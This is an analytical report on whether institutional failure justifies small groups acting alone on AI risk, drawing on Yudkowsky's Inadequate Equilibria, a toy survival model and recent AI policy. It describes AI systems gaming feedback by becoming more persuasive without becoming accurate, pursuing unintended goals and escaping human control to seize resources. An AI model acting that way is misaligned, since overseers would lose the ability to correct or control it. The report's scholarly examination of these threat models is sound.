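# Civilizational inadequacy as a justification for unilateral action on AI risk

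## What civilizational inadequacy and unilateral action mean

Civilizational inadequacy is the claim that a society's institutions predictably fail to fix a serious problem even when people know about it and have a remedy. Some people use this claim to justify unilateral action on AI risk, which is action by a small group without wider consent. They expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, expect governments and other institutions to fail to prevent it, and conclude that a small group may act alone or even has a duty to. People use both terms loosely, which causes much of the disagreement about the argument.

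### AGI, alignment and the expectation of catastrophe

The feared catastrophe usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about the threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes giving AI systems the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this and several other definitions, arguing that human cognition is not meaningfully general, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The argument about acting alone depends little on who is right, because it requires only systems so capable that people could lose control of them, or that whoever held them could overpower everyone else.

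Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers cannot write that intention directly into the system, so they train it and hope that the right behavior results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes two ways training can fail. First, developers may reward a poor proxy for the goal they have in mind. In one experiment, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

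Some researchers expect failures of this kind to end in catastrophe unless people take special measures to prevent it. The best-known case for this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) lays out the argument. Engineers build a modern AI system by running an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will do in new conditions. Training therefore shapes a system's goals only indirectly, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and humans went on to invent sweeteners with no food value. A system far more capable than people, pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it, would take the resources it needed, and people would lose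 the contest for them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists related arguments, including Ajeya Cotra's 2022 claim that the most straightforward way of building advanced AI probably leads to loss of control without specific countermeasures. The evidence from actual systems is weaker than the argument. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that researchers could not yet reliably tell whether the worrying behavior they had observed would grow into one.

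### How institutions get stuck

The theory of institutional failure behind this justification comes mostly from Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when a person may reasonably conclude that they know better than the experts and officials in charge. He starts with the stock market, where thousands of highly paid people hunt for mispriced shares. Anyone who finds one can profit by trading on it, and the trade corrects the price, so an amateur who thinks they have spotted an error is almost certainly wrong. Most of society has no such mechanism. Yudkowsky calls a system inadequate at a task when its members could achieve some widely wanted result at a given cost but don't. He sorts the causes into three groups.

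In the simplest case, the people who decide do not gain from the fix, or would lose by it. In another, the knowledge exists but cannot reach those who decide. An official who hears urgent advice from five hundred people cannot tell which one is right, just as a used-car buyer cannot rely on the seller's word, because a dishonest seller would say the same thing. Yudkowsky gives most weight to the remaining cause, bad equilibria that nobody can escape by acting alone. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing course while the others do not. Some equilibria are worse for everybody than another that would be just as stable. Buyers and sellers on a poor classified-ads website might all prefer a better site, but the first one to move would find it empty.

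Yudkowsky's main example concerns babies who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. American hospitals used a formula whose fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver damage. Babies given fish oil seemed to do better. In a trial he cites, 4 of 42 babies on fish oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 on soybean oil. Yet in 2016 an American doctor still needed special permission to use Omegaven, the fish-oil product. He argues that the researchers who could have run a large, decisive trial had little to gain from it, and that the few people who understood how the body processes fats could not make their alarm stand out from everyone else's. He adds that doctors who departed from standard practice risked dismissal, and hospitals that tolerated them risked lawsuits.

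The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven on July 27, 2018, the year after the book came out, according to Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018). The article also reports that Texas Children's Hospital had treated nearly 300 babies with it over the previous decade, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's statement that in 2012 only one American hospital, in Boston, could provide it. In AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018), FDA staff explained that the two studies they reviewed were neither designed nor large enough to show that fish oil was better than soybean oil, or even that it was no worse. The agency approved it as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had the liver condition, but did not endorse it for prevention. Yudkowsky thought the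 system was withholding an obvious remedy, but the regulator considered the drug promising and not yet properly tested. The delay may still have led to deaths, but the claim that a remedy is available is itself a judgment, and people often disagree about it.

Yudkowsky argues that one well-placed altruist can often repair a system with one broken part, but that someone working alone usually can't repair one with two or more, unless they are a billionaire. He does not conclude that clever outsiders should take over, but he thinks people can still do better in their own affairs. For example, he describes treating his wife's winter depression by hanging more than a hundred bright bulbs around their apartment. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that sloppy reasoners will find inadequacy every time they look for it, whether or not it is there.

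### Slow, failing, or unable to succeed

People who call institutions inadequate on AI may mean that the institutions are slow, are failing, or cannot succeed. Each claim needs different evidence.

Hardly anyone disputes that governments are slow to respond to AI risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly but evidence about their risks arrives late. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave its people exposed. Some delay is therefore a reasonable response to ignorance, and it becomes failure only if the danger arrives before the remedy. Anyone who argues that governments are failing because they are slow is also assuming something about timing, often that AGI will arrive soon, and ought to defend that assumption separately.

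To show that institutions are failing on AI now, a critic has to point to an available remedy that the people responsible are not using. Some evidence supports such a case. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary at the start of 2026, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into law, and they note that firms may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. But they also call alignment an open scientific problem, so governments are not ignoring a known solution to it. The available remedies include safety rules, pauses in development and limits on what AI systems may access, and informed people disagree about how well each would work and what its downsides would be. This puts the critic of AI policy in a weaker position than the critic of soybean oil, who could point to an existing product and some trial results.

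The claim that institutions cannot succeed is a prediction about every future attempt. Supporting it requires more than evidence that they are slow or currently failing. It requires an explanation of why the failure is stable, such as a race to the bottom in which every company cuts its precautions because it expects its rivals to cut theirs. Even stable failures sometimes end. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book, Yudkowsky criticizes the Bank of Japan for creating too little money and says its governors would have gained nothing personally from a better policy. The bank had refused to change under pressure from earlier governments. Then Shinzo Abe made monetary policy part of his election platform, and a new governor reversed course. Yudkowsky writes that output, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3 percent. One good stretch of growth is weak evidence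 that the policy caused it, but the institution did change. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't treat the case as hopeless either. AI Frontiers reports that the book calls for collective action on an unprecedented scale and cites the Cold War and the ozone layer as dangers that humanity handled. A case for unilateral action that depends on collective action being impossible therefore needs support from other sources.

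### What makes an action unilateral

Unilateral action is action by one person, group, company or state that significantly affects others who have not agreed to it, either themselves or through a body entitled to decide for them. Whether a body is entitled to do so depends on its legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others. A parliament legislating for its own citizens is a fairly clear case of legitimacy, but many other cases are unclear. Unilateral actions also differ in whether they can be undone. A mistake does less harm when the action is reversible, since people who had no say beforehand may still get one afterwards.

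| Case | Does it affect others? | Did they agree? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pauses its own training | Mainly through lost products and rivals' gains | It needs no outsider's agreement | Yes, by resuming |
| A company trains a dangerous model | Potentially everyone | Seldom | Only while the company controls every copy |
| An employee leaks information | Depends on what the employee leaks | Sometimes, through whistleblower law | No |
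| Activists attack a laboratory | Staff, neighbors, owners | No | Not deaths or injuries |
| One state disables another's data centers | The other state's people, users abroad | At most the attacker's own citizens | Depends on the method |

A company that pauses its own AI training is not acting unilaterally in the sense used here, though people often classify it that way. The pause does affect outsiders, since customers may lose a product, investors may lose money, and a less careful rival may take the lead. But unless the company has signed a contract to the contrary, nobody had a right to its continued training, and its rivals remain as free as before. If it sabotaged its competitors to make them pause too, it would be acting unilaterally, however good its reasons, because it would be imposing restraint on others.

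Training a dangerous model fits the definition of unilateral action better than the pause does, even though it looks like ordinary business. If the model helps someone build a weapon, or escapes control, the harm falls on people who may never have heard of the company. The absence of a law against training it does not mean they consented, because a legislature may never have considered the risk, and even one that examined and permitted it can decide only for its own citizens. The developer can delete the model while every copy is on its own machines, but not after a theft or a public release. If the model escapes control, there may also be no way back, since Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a state with no clear path to regaining it. Defenders of drastic measures can therefore fairly argue that ordinary AI development already includes unilateral action, and that a critic who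 objects to acting without consent has to object to some of it as well.

A leak can't be taken back, and whether it counts as unilateral depends almost entirely on its content. An employee who gives a regulator evidence of illegal conduct acts against the employer's wishes, but if a legislature has protected such disclosures, a body entitled to decide has agreed to them in advance. No such body has agreed to an employee posting a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) online, which exposes strangers to whatever the model can do.

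The attack on a laboratory is the easiest to classify. Any deaths it caused would be irreversible, even if the owners could rebuild the laboratory. It would be unilateral even if the attackers' forecast of catastrophe were correct, because the tests depend on who agreed to the act, not on who was right. For the same reason, calling an act unilateral does not settle whether it is wrong. Someone who drags an unconscious stranger out of a burning house also acts without consent, and few people would object.

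Governments can act unilaterally too. If a state disables another's data centers after a proper vote in its own parliament, that vote may authorize the attack on behalf of its own citizens, but not on behalf of the people across the border whose hospitals and businesses relied on those machines, or customers in third countries. It would be different if both states had joined a treaty that provided for such enforcement, because the target would have agreed to the procedure beforehand. Without something like that, the state is in the same position as the activists, but with far greater means. A cyberattack that shuts the servers down for a week may leave them intact, while a missile strike would damage or destroy them, and either could start a conflict that neither government can stop.

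The argument from civilizational inadequacy leads its supporters toward three forms of action. The first is a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from causing an AI catastrophe. Its proponents usually imagine performing it with AGI. The second is for a company or a state to try to build advanced AI before less careful rivals do, or to build it in secret. The third is drastic advocacy, which means trying to force a change in AI policy or development by means beyond ordinary persuasion, from hunger strikes and blockades to violence. The mildest forms of drastic advocacy are barely unilateral, because a hunger striker who puts pressure on a company bears the physical risk, and the company can still refuse.

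## The argument from failing institutions to acting alone

Defenders of unilateral action on AI risk seldom write out their whole argument. For the conclusion to follow, it needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless someone takes special measures to prevent it.
2. Governments and other institutions will not take those measures in time.
3. A small group could change the outcome.
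4. The group's attempt would do more good than harm, even counting its effects on everybody else's efforts.
5. No moral constraint forbids the attempt.

Someone who accepts all five premises should agree that the group may act without wider consent. The stronger claim, that the group must act, needs a further premise about how much risk people must take on, and may impose on others, when they believe they can prevent a disaster.

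Defenders put most of their work into the first two premises. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book to show that catastrophe is likely. To argue that institutions will not act in time, defenders draw on Yudkowsky's theory of bad incentives and on how governments handled earlier dangers. They have less to say about whether a small group could change the outcome. Some describe what a group that controlled AGI might do with it. But even if only a drastic act would be enough, it doesn't follow that one is available, though the inference is tempting.

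Defenders often assume the last two premises without argument. If nearly everyone is going to die anyway, it seems that an attempt can do no further harm and that a moral rule against it is dispensable. Defenders who do consider the harm sometimes reply that one determined group is far more likely to succeed than all the major governments acting together, so the side effects cannot matter much. Whether they are right depends on several probabilities, and the first two premises cover only some of them.

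### Why pessimism about institutions is not enough

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are inventions, not estimates. Let q be the chance that institutions act in time, and assume that humanity survives if they do. Let r be the chance of survival if they don't, perhaps because alignment turns out to be easier than people feared, or because developers are careful or lucky. If nobody makes a unilateral attempt, the chance of survival is

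S = q + (1 − q)r

Now suppose a small group does make an attempt. With probability s it succeeds and humanity survives. With probability h it causes the catastrophe itself, for example because the group loses control of the AI system it meant to use. In the remaining cases the attempt fails without disaster, but it makes institutions less likely to act, so q falls by an amount d. (The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that such damage begins while a group is still preparing.) Write S′ for the chance of survival after a failed attempt, which is S worked out with q − d in place of q. The chance of survival with the attempt is then

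s + (1 − s − h)S′

In all three cases in the table, the attempt has a 5 percent chance of succeeding (s = 0.05) and a 2 percent chance of causing the catastrophe (h = 0.02).

| Case | q | r | d | Survival without the attempt | Survival with the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, with damage to institutions | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.28 | about 0.273 |
| Pessimistic, with no damage | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 | about 0.310 |
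| Close to hopeless, with damage | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 | about 0.030 | about 0.073 |

In the top row, institutions fail nine times in ten and catastrophe follows 72 percent of the time. Both premises that defenders work hardest to establish are true, but the attempt still lowers the chance of survival. In the middle row the outlook is just as bad, but the attempt raises the chance of survival. The two cases differ only in how the attempt affects other people's efforts, and nobody can learn that by studying how likely catastrophe is or how badly governments perform.

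Some rearranging shows where the gains and losses come from. The attempt raises the chance of survival only if

s(1 − S) > hS + (1 − s − h)(1 − r)d

The left side is the chance that the attempt saves a world that would otherwise have been lost. On the right, hS is the chance that it destroys a world that would have survived, and the other term is the loss from making institutions less likely to act. In the top row, the gain is 0.036 and the two losses total about 0.043. In the bottom row, the gain is about 0.049 and the losses total about 0.005, because there was little chance of survival to lose. A group in that position could eliminate the institutions' entire 1 percent chance and still leave humanity with a better chance of survival than before, about 0.069.

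The attempt in the top row falls just short of breaking even. It would break even if it lowered institutions' chance of success by about 4 percentage points instead of 5, or if its own chance of success were about 6 percent instead of 5. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a percentage point, so a group facing similar odds could not know whether it was helping.

The model also favors the attempt in one respect, because a failed attempt can weaken institutions but doesn't change r. A failed attempt might well frighten rival developers into hurrying, which would make survival without government action less likely too. Suppose q is only 0.01 but r is 0.20, so the group is right to expect little from governments but other routes to survival remain open. The probability of survival without the attempt is 0.208. If a failed attempt reduces q to zero and r to 0.15, the probability of survival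 with the attempt is about 0.19. Pessimism about governments is therefore not enough to justify acting alone. The case also needs pessimism about every other route to survival, or good reason to think that the attempt would do those routes little damage.

The model also measures only survival. A rise from 0.28 to 0.31 has the same value whether the survivors govern themselves or live under the permanent rule of the people who made the attempt. The model omits any harm to people the group kills or coerces, as well as moral constraints that might forbid an attempt even if it improved the odds of survival.

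### The same civilization

A group that considers the other routes nearly hopeless has to trust its own judgment. Yet its members went to the same universities as the officials they distrust, read much of the same research, and compete for money and esteem like everybody else. If the civilization that produced them predictably gets important things wrong, it is unclear why they would be an exception. This self-application objection casts doubt on both the premise that the group would do better and the premise that institutions will fail, because the group also relies on its own judgment to predict that failure.

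Yudkowsky's reply is that the fault usually lies in the incentives people face, so people with ordinary brains can do better once those incentives stop applying to them. *Book Review* (2017), a discussion of his book on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with made-up scores for the governors of the Bank of Japan. A governor gains 10 points if the economy booms, whether he kept money tight or created a lot of it. If the economy collapses, he loses 10 points for loose money but nothing for tight money, which central bankers consider respectable. A governor who gives tight money a 20 percent chance of producing a boom will therefore stick with it unless he thinks loose money has a better than 60 percent chance. All the governors could know which policy was better for Japan and still choose the other one. An outsider with no reputation at stake could say which was better.

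In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to his own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People in Europe who worked on existential risk asked him why the institute expected to do better than academia. He answered that it relied on individual donations, so its researchers did not have to compete for space in prestigious journals and could take on long, risky projects. He complains that his questioners thought he was calling his colleagues better people than academics, when he meant only that they had different incentives.

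The reply is partly right. Belonging to a failing civilization isn't enough reason to dismiss a small group, because some parts of a civilization fail much worse than others. But a group that escapes one set of incentives usually acquires another. If it has told its donors and recruits that it alone can prevent a catastrophe, it has an incentive to overlook evidence that someone else might. A research institute can live on donations because research needs little money. A group that means to build AGI first needs investors, computer chips, a large staff and a way to keep up with its rivals, and by then it has become the kind of institution that Yudkowsky's theory describes. So the groups best placed to escape bad incentives may be too small to change the outcome.

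### When to trust one's own judgment

This dispute reflects a more general one about how far people should trust themselves when they disagree with experts. Yudkowsky uses "modesty" for the view that you can't expect to do something unusually well, since you may be fooling yourself about your abilities. As he reports the argument in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, you may think someone's standards of evidence must be poor because their conclusion seems wrong to you, but they can think the same about yours.

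*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) defends a strong version of this view. Lewis argues that on most questions people should give almost no weight to the answer they personally find most persuasive, and should instead follow an idealized consensus of experts. He thinks effective altruists and rationalists, in whose communities much of the debate about AI catastrophe developed, particularly need this advice.

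Yudkowsky thinks the rule throws away evidence. Someone who has checked an expert's past predictions, or followed the argument step by step, knows more than just that two people disagree. Elsewhere in his book he objects that if people must defer to the majority, atheists ought to start believing in God, and that anyone who makes an exception there is using their own judgment again. Lewis avoids the crude form of this objection by appealing to experts, but people still have to decide who the experts are. Yudkowsky recommends judging case by case whether to trust yourself over a particular part of society, and checking the results whenever you can.

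Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in general, but it does little to support unilateral action. Experts disagree about AI catastrophe, so deferring to them yields middling probabilities, which weaken the case for acting alone. If q is 0.3 and r is 0.5, for instance, the probability of survival without an attempt is 0.65. An attempt with the same 5 percent chance of success and 2 percent chance of disaster would then raise that probability only if it lowered the institutions' chances by less than about 1 percentage point. Acting alone therefore looks worthwhile only to a group that firmly rejects modesty, and the group has to be right to reject it.

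Yudkowsky's most prominent example of people being right to overrule the authorities is the Bank of Japan, whose change of policy in 2013 he credits with turning falling output into growth. Barnett (2023) checked this against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. Apart from the drop in the Great Recession, output had not been falling before 2013. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, but Barnett found no clear change in the trend after the new governor took over, and no lasting rise in inflation until at least 2022.

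Economists who studied the policy also found it disappointing. Gertler (2017), in *Rethinking the Power of Forward Guidance*, said that the bank's state-of-the-art measures of 2013, including an inflation target and promises about future policy, had "only very limited success in reflating the economy". Conventional theory had predicted much more. Gertler attributes the gap to a known flaw in the standard models, which make promises about distant interest rates look implausibly powerful. *Bank of Japan’s Monetary Policy to Work on Expectations* (2023) explains differently why the bank missed its 2 percent inflation target between 2013 and 2022. When prices have been stable for years, everybody expects them to stay stable and knows that everybody else does too. To change that, a central bank has to shift both what people expect of prices and what they think others expect.

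None of this shows that the bank was right to keep money tight, and Barnett does not think it was. Yudkowsky's defenders can argue that the bank never loosened policy enough to test his view properly, but if so, his best-known example of an outsider knowing better is still untested.

Yudkowsky half concedes another weakness in the example. He imagines a believer in modesty calling it the unfairest test possible, because governments only try the most respectable of the policies he favors. Nobel laureates had criticized the bank before he did, so even a clear success would have shown only that an amateur can pick the right side in a dispute among eminent economists. A group planning to act alone on AI can find eminent scientists who share its fear of catastrophe, but it would have far more trouble finding eminent people who recommend that a small group take drastic action without asking anyone.

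### Knowing better and acting better

Even if the group has judged the danger correctly and the governments it distrusts will fail, that settles only q and perhaps r. It leaves s, h and d open, because they depend on what the group can do, how safely it can do it, and how other people would respond.

Yudkowsky himself insists on a similar distinction. He writes in *Living in an Inadequate World* that choosing between experts is like guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometer race, while making an original contribution is like running the race and winning it. He thinks a thoughtful person can often pick a side in an existing dispute, and about once a year can combine what unorthodox experts know into something that works better for their own use. He estimates that most people can substantially improve on what civilization knows zero to two times in their lives, after years of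 effort. He allows that a few people might do so as many as ten times, but considers anyone who counts more than that a crackpot. He also thinks people should ask how much work it would take to do better, not just whether someone could.

It was reasonable for Yudkowsky to act on his own judgment when he put up bright lights to treat his wife's winter depression. According to *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the test cost about $600, and the couple could see within a season whether it was helping and take the bulbs down if it was not. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly returned in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights, which is some evidence that the lights were responsible. Even so, he says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people. A group that acted unilaterally to prevent an AI catastrophe would have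 almost none of these advantages. It might get only one try, could not undo it, and would be experimenting on people who never agreed to take part.

Practice matters because confident people misjudge institutions in both directions. Yudkowsky suspected that theoretical physics had become unsound, so after physicists had ruled out 90 percent of the mass range in which the Higgs boson might lie, he bet $25 at even odds that they would never find it. They found it in the remaining 10 percent, and he paid and gave the field more credit afterwards. He recommends making such bets constantly, because losing them teaches people where their judgment is bad. A group that has never attempted anything like the act it is planning has no such losses to learn from. Its members may have an excellent record at predicting what AI systems will do, but controlling one in an emergency and guessing how a foreign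 government will react are different skills.

Failing institutions are a weaker reason to act alone when acting alone means competing with others. Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, summarizes the book as advising that going against received opinion can make sense when the authorities in a field have badly designed incentives, but usually fails when the aim is to beat many others to something scarce that they all want, such as money or fame. Criticizing a government's AI policy is therefore the kind of contrarianism that can work, while trying to build AGI before anyone else is the kind that usually fails, because the group would be competing with well-funded companies for the same researchers and chips, and caring more about safety would not help it get them. Yudkowsky calls overlooking this the Free Energy Fallacy, the belief that you can win simply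 by being better at the part you care about. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's closing chapter, he adds that an opportunity may be "exploitable-to-someone but not exploitable-to-you".

Some forms of unilateral action avoid that competition. A hunger striker doesn't need computer chips, and a saboteur needs few of the skills required to build AGI. But they still have to judge how companies, governments and the public will respond, and correctly forecasting catastrophe doesn't help them do that. People who share the forecast may disagree about whether a blockade would attract new allies or drive away existing ones.

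Even where the case for acting alone is strongest, a group that overestimates its abilities can lower the chance of survival by acting. In the nearly hopeless case above, the attempt more than doubled the chance of survival, assuming it had a 5 percent chance of success. If the group had overestimated itself tenfold, so that its real chance of success was 0.5 percent, and nothing else changed, the attempt would slightly lower the chance of survival, from about 2.98 percent to about 2.93 percent.

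## Whether institutions will act in time

Nobody can check in advance whether governments will act on AI in time, so people who expect them to fail usually argue from an earlier case. In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, cited gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Critch had suggested that a company could win influential outsiders' help with regulation by showing them surprising AI capabilities. Wentworth replied that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, even though scientists had demonstrated its dangers and there were ideas for regulating it. He saw no reason to expect more from demonstrations of dangerous AI.

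### What happened to gain-of-function research

Wentworth thought gain-of-function research should be easier to ban than AI development. People know what a plague looks like, whereas the AI problems that worry him most are hard to notice, and there is far less money in making viruses more dangerous than in making AI more capable. Another participant in the discussion told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned as a test before proposing anything harder.

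Other differences make AI look easier to control. An engineered virus threatens individuals more than states, but an AI system that could help overthrow a government would alarm the people with the power to regulate it. The contrast isn't sharp, since COVID-19 put the American and Chinese governments under heavy strain. AI developers are also easier to find than researchers doing dangerous work on viruses, who may need only one laboratory. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that the most advanced AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain.

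American policy on gain-of-function research has changed since Wentworth wrote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, the term "gain of function" entered public debate in 2011, when people used it for two federally funded projects on H5N1 bird flu. The government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017. President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025, and his administration issued a standing policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on July 20, 2026.

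The U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen spread or resist treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent board must review any project that might lead to such an outcome before an agency may fund it. Researchers can lose access to federal life-science money for up to five years if they fail to recognize and report dangerous work they had not anticipated. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

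The prohibition has large gaps. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organizations would require further legislation. Senator Rand Paul has introduced bills for independent oversight several times, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Microbiologists also dispute whether the policy is a remedy at all. Their professional society warns that its broad definitions will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, which reports that the policy is planned to take effect in mid-November 2026.

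So Wentworth was right about 2022, but the United States has since banned funding, which counts against taking his example to show that governments never act on such dangers. The timing still gives him some support, because the ban came fifteen years after the bird flu dispute and followed a pandemic that Trump and many other American politicians blame on a laboratory. If the pandemic is what moved them, it took a disaster to achieve what demonstrations had not, and governments might not get the chance to act after a first AI disaster.

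The US government stopped gain-of-function research mainly by refusing to fund it. Withholding government money would hardly slow AI companies, which raise most of their money from investors and customers. To stop them, a government would have to forbid something that people are eager to fund, and the gain-of-function ban is only modest evidence that it could do so.

### Laws, promises and talks on AI

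By late 2026 governments had taken many steps on AI, but much of what they had done was not legally binding. The strongest law is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and it can order a dangerous model off the European market. However, European legislators have postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

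In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. These laws may expose a careless company, and the European law could keep a particular model out of a large market, but none of them prohibits building AGI. People who think careful testing would prevent a catastrophe can see these laws as a start, while those who think only a halt would prevent one can fairly say that no government has begun to act.

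Binding rules can also be revoked. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments increasingly treat loss of control as a serious danger, and cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The paper also cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which twenty-eight countries voiced concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and a 2024 agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes. These are real signs of concern, but a declaration doesn't oblige companies to act.

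In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The companies can drop it when a competitor pulls ahead, as they can their own safety policies and pauses.

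Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The rest of the plan remains a proposal because it needs other companies and governments to agree. The essay is evidence that not everyone in the race wants to keep racing, which fits Yudkowsky's account of a bad equilibrium.

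The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not yet made promises to each other about what they will build. In late September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He planned to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. The same article reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

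An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, and officials who talk regularly may find it easier to negotiate limits later, though that may take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972.

### What the pessimists ask governments to do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has produced the most demanding proposal for government action. MIRI did technical research on alignment for most of its history, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on its technical governance team published a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI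 substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think that might take decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition, since a halt by one country would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did nothing about everyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

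The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

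To enforce those limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

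The treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and could escape monitoring. Restricting research might be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could take further steps to disrupt a project.

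Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They expect it to appear if world leaders come to understand the danger, and they suggest building up to the full agreement from smaller steps, such as exchanging information. Although MIRI's staff are among the harshest critics of how institutions have handled AI, they are asking governments to carry out a larger and more intrusive program than any law now in force. In the terms of Yudkowsky's theory, they think that leaders still lack crucial knowledge and that a verified agreement could release everyone from the race, and institutions failing for those reasons might still succeed.

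A defender of unilateral action could answer that people propose treaties they don't expect anyone to sign. That is true, and the draft doesn't show how likely governments are to adopt it. But it weakens any argument that cites MIRI's pessimism as proof that collective action is impossible. It also gives critics of governments a specific remedy, which the first section found mostly missing from their case. People can still dispute whether the remedy would work and whether its benefits would justify the surveillance and the lost technology.

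### Would self-interest stop a race?

Even leaders who understood the danger might keep racing because they expected their rivals to. Two mathematical models from 2025 and 2026 lead to nearly opposite conclusions about this. Roussel and colleagues find that two self-interested countries may both choose a moratorium if they consider a catastrophe bad enough. In Tan's model (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2026), two rivals deploy AGI too early however bad the catastrophe would be.

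| | Roussel and colleagues | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| When do the players choose? | Once, before anyone has built superintelligence | Near the end of a race already under way |
| What can they choose? | To race or to pause | To deploy first or to follow |
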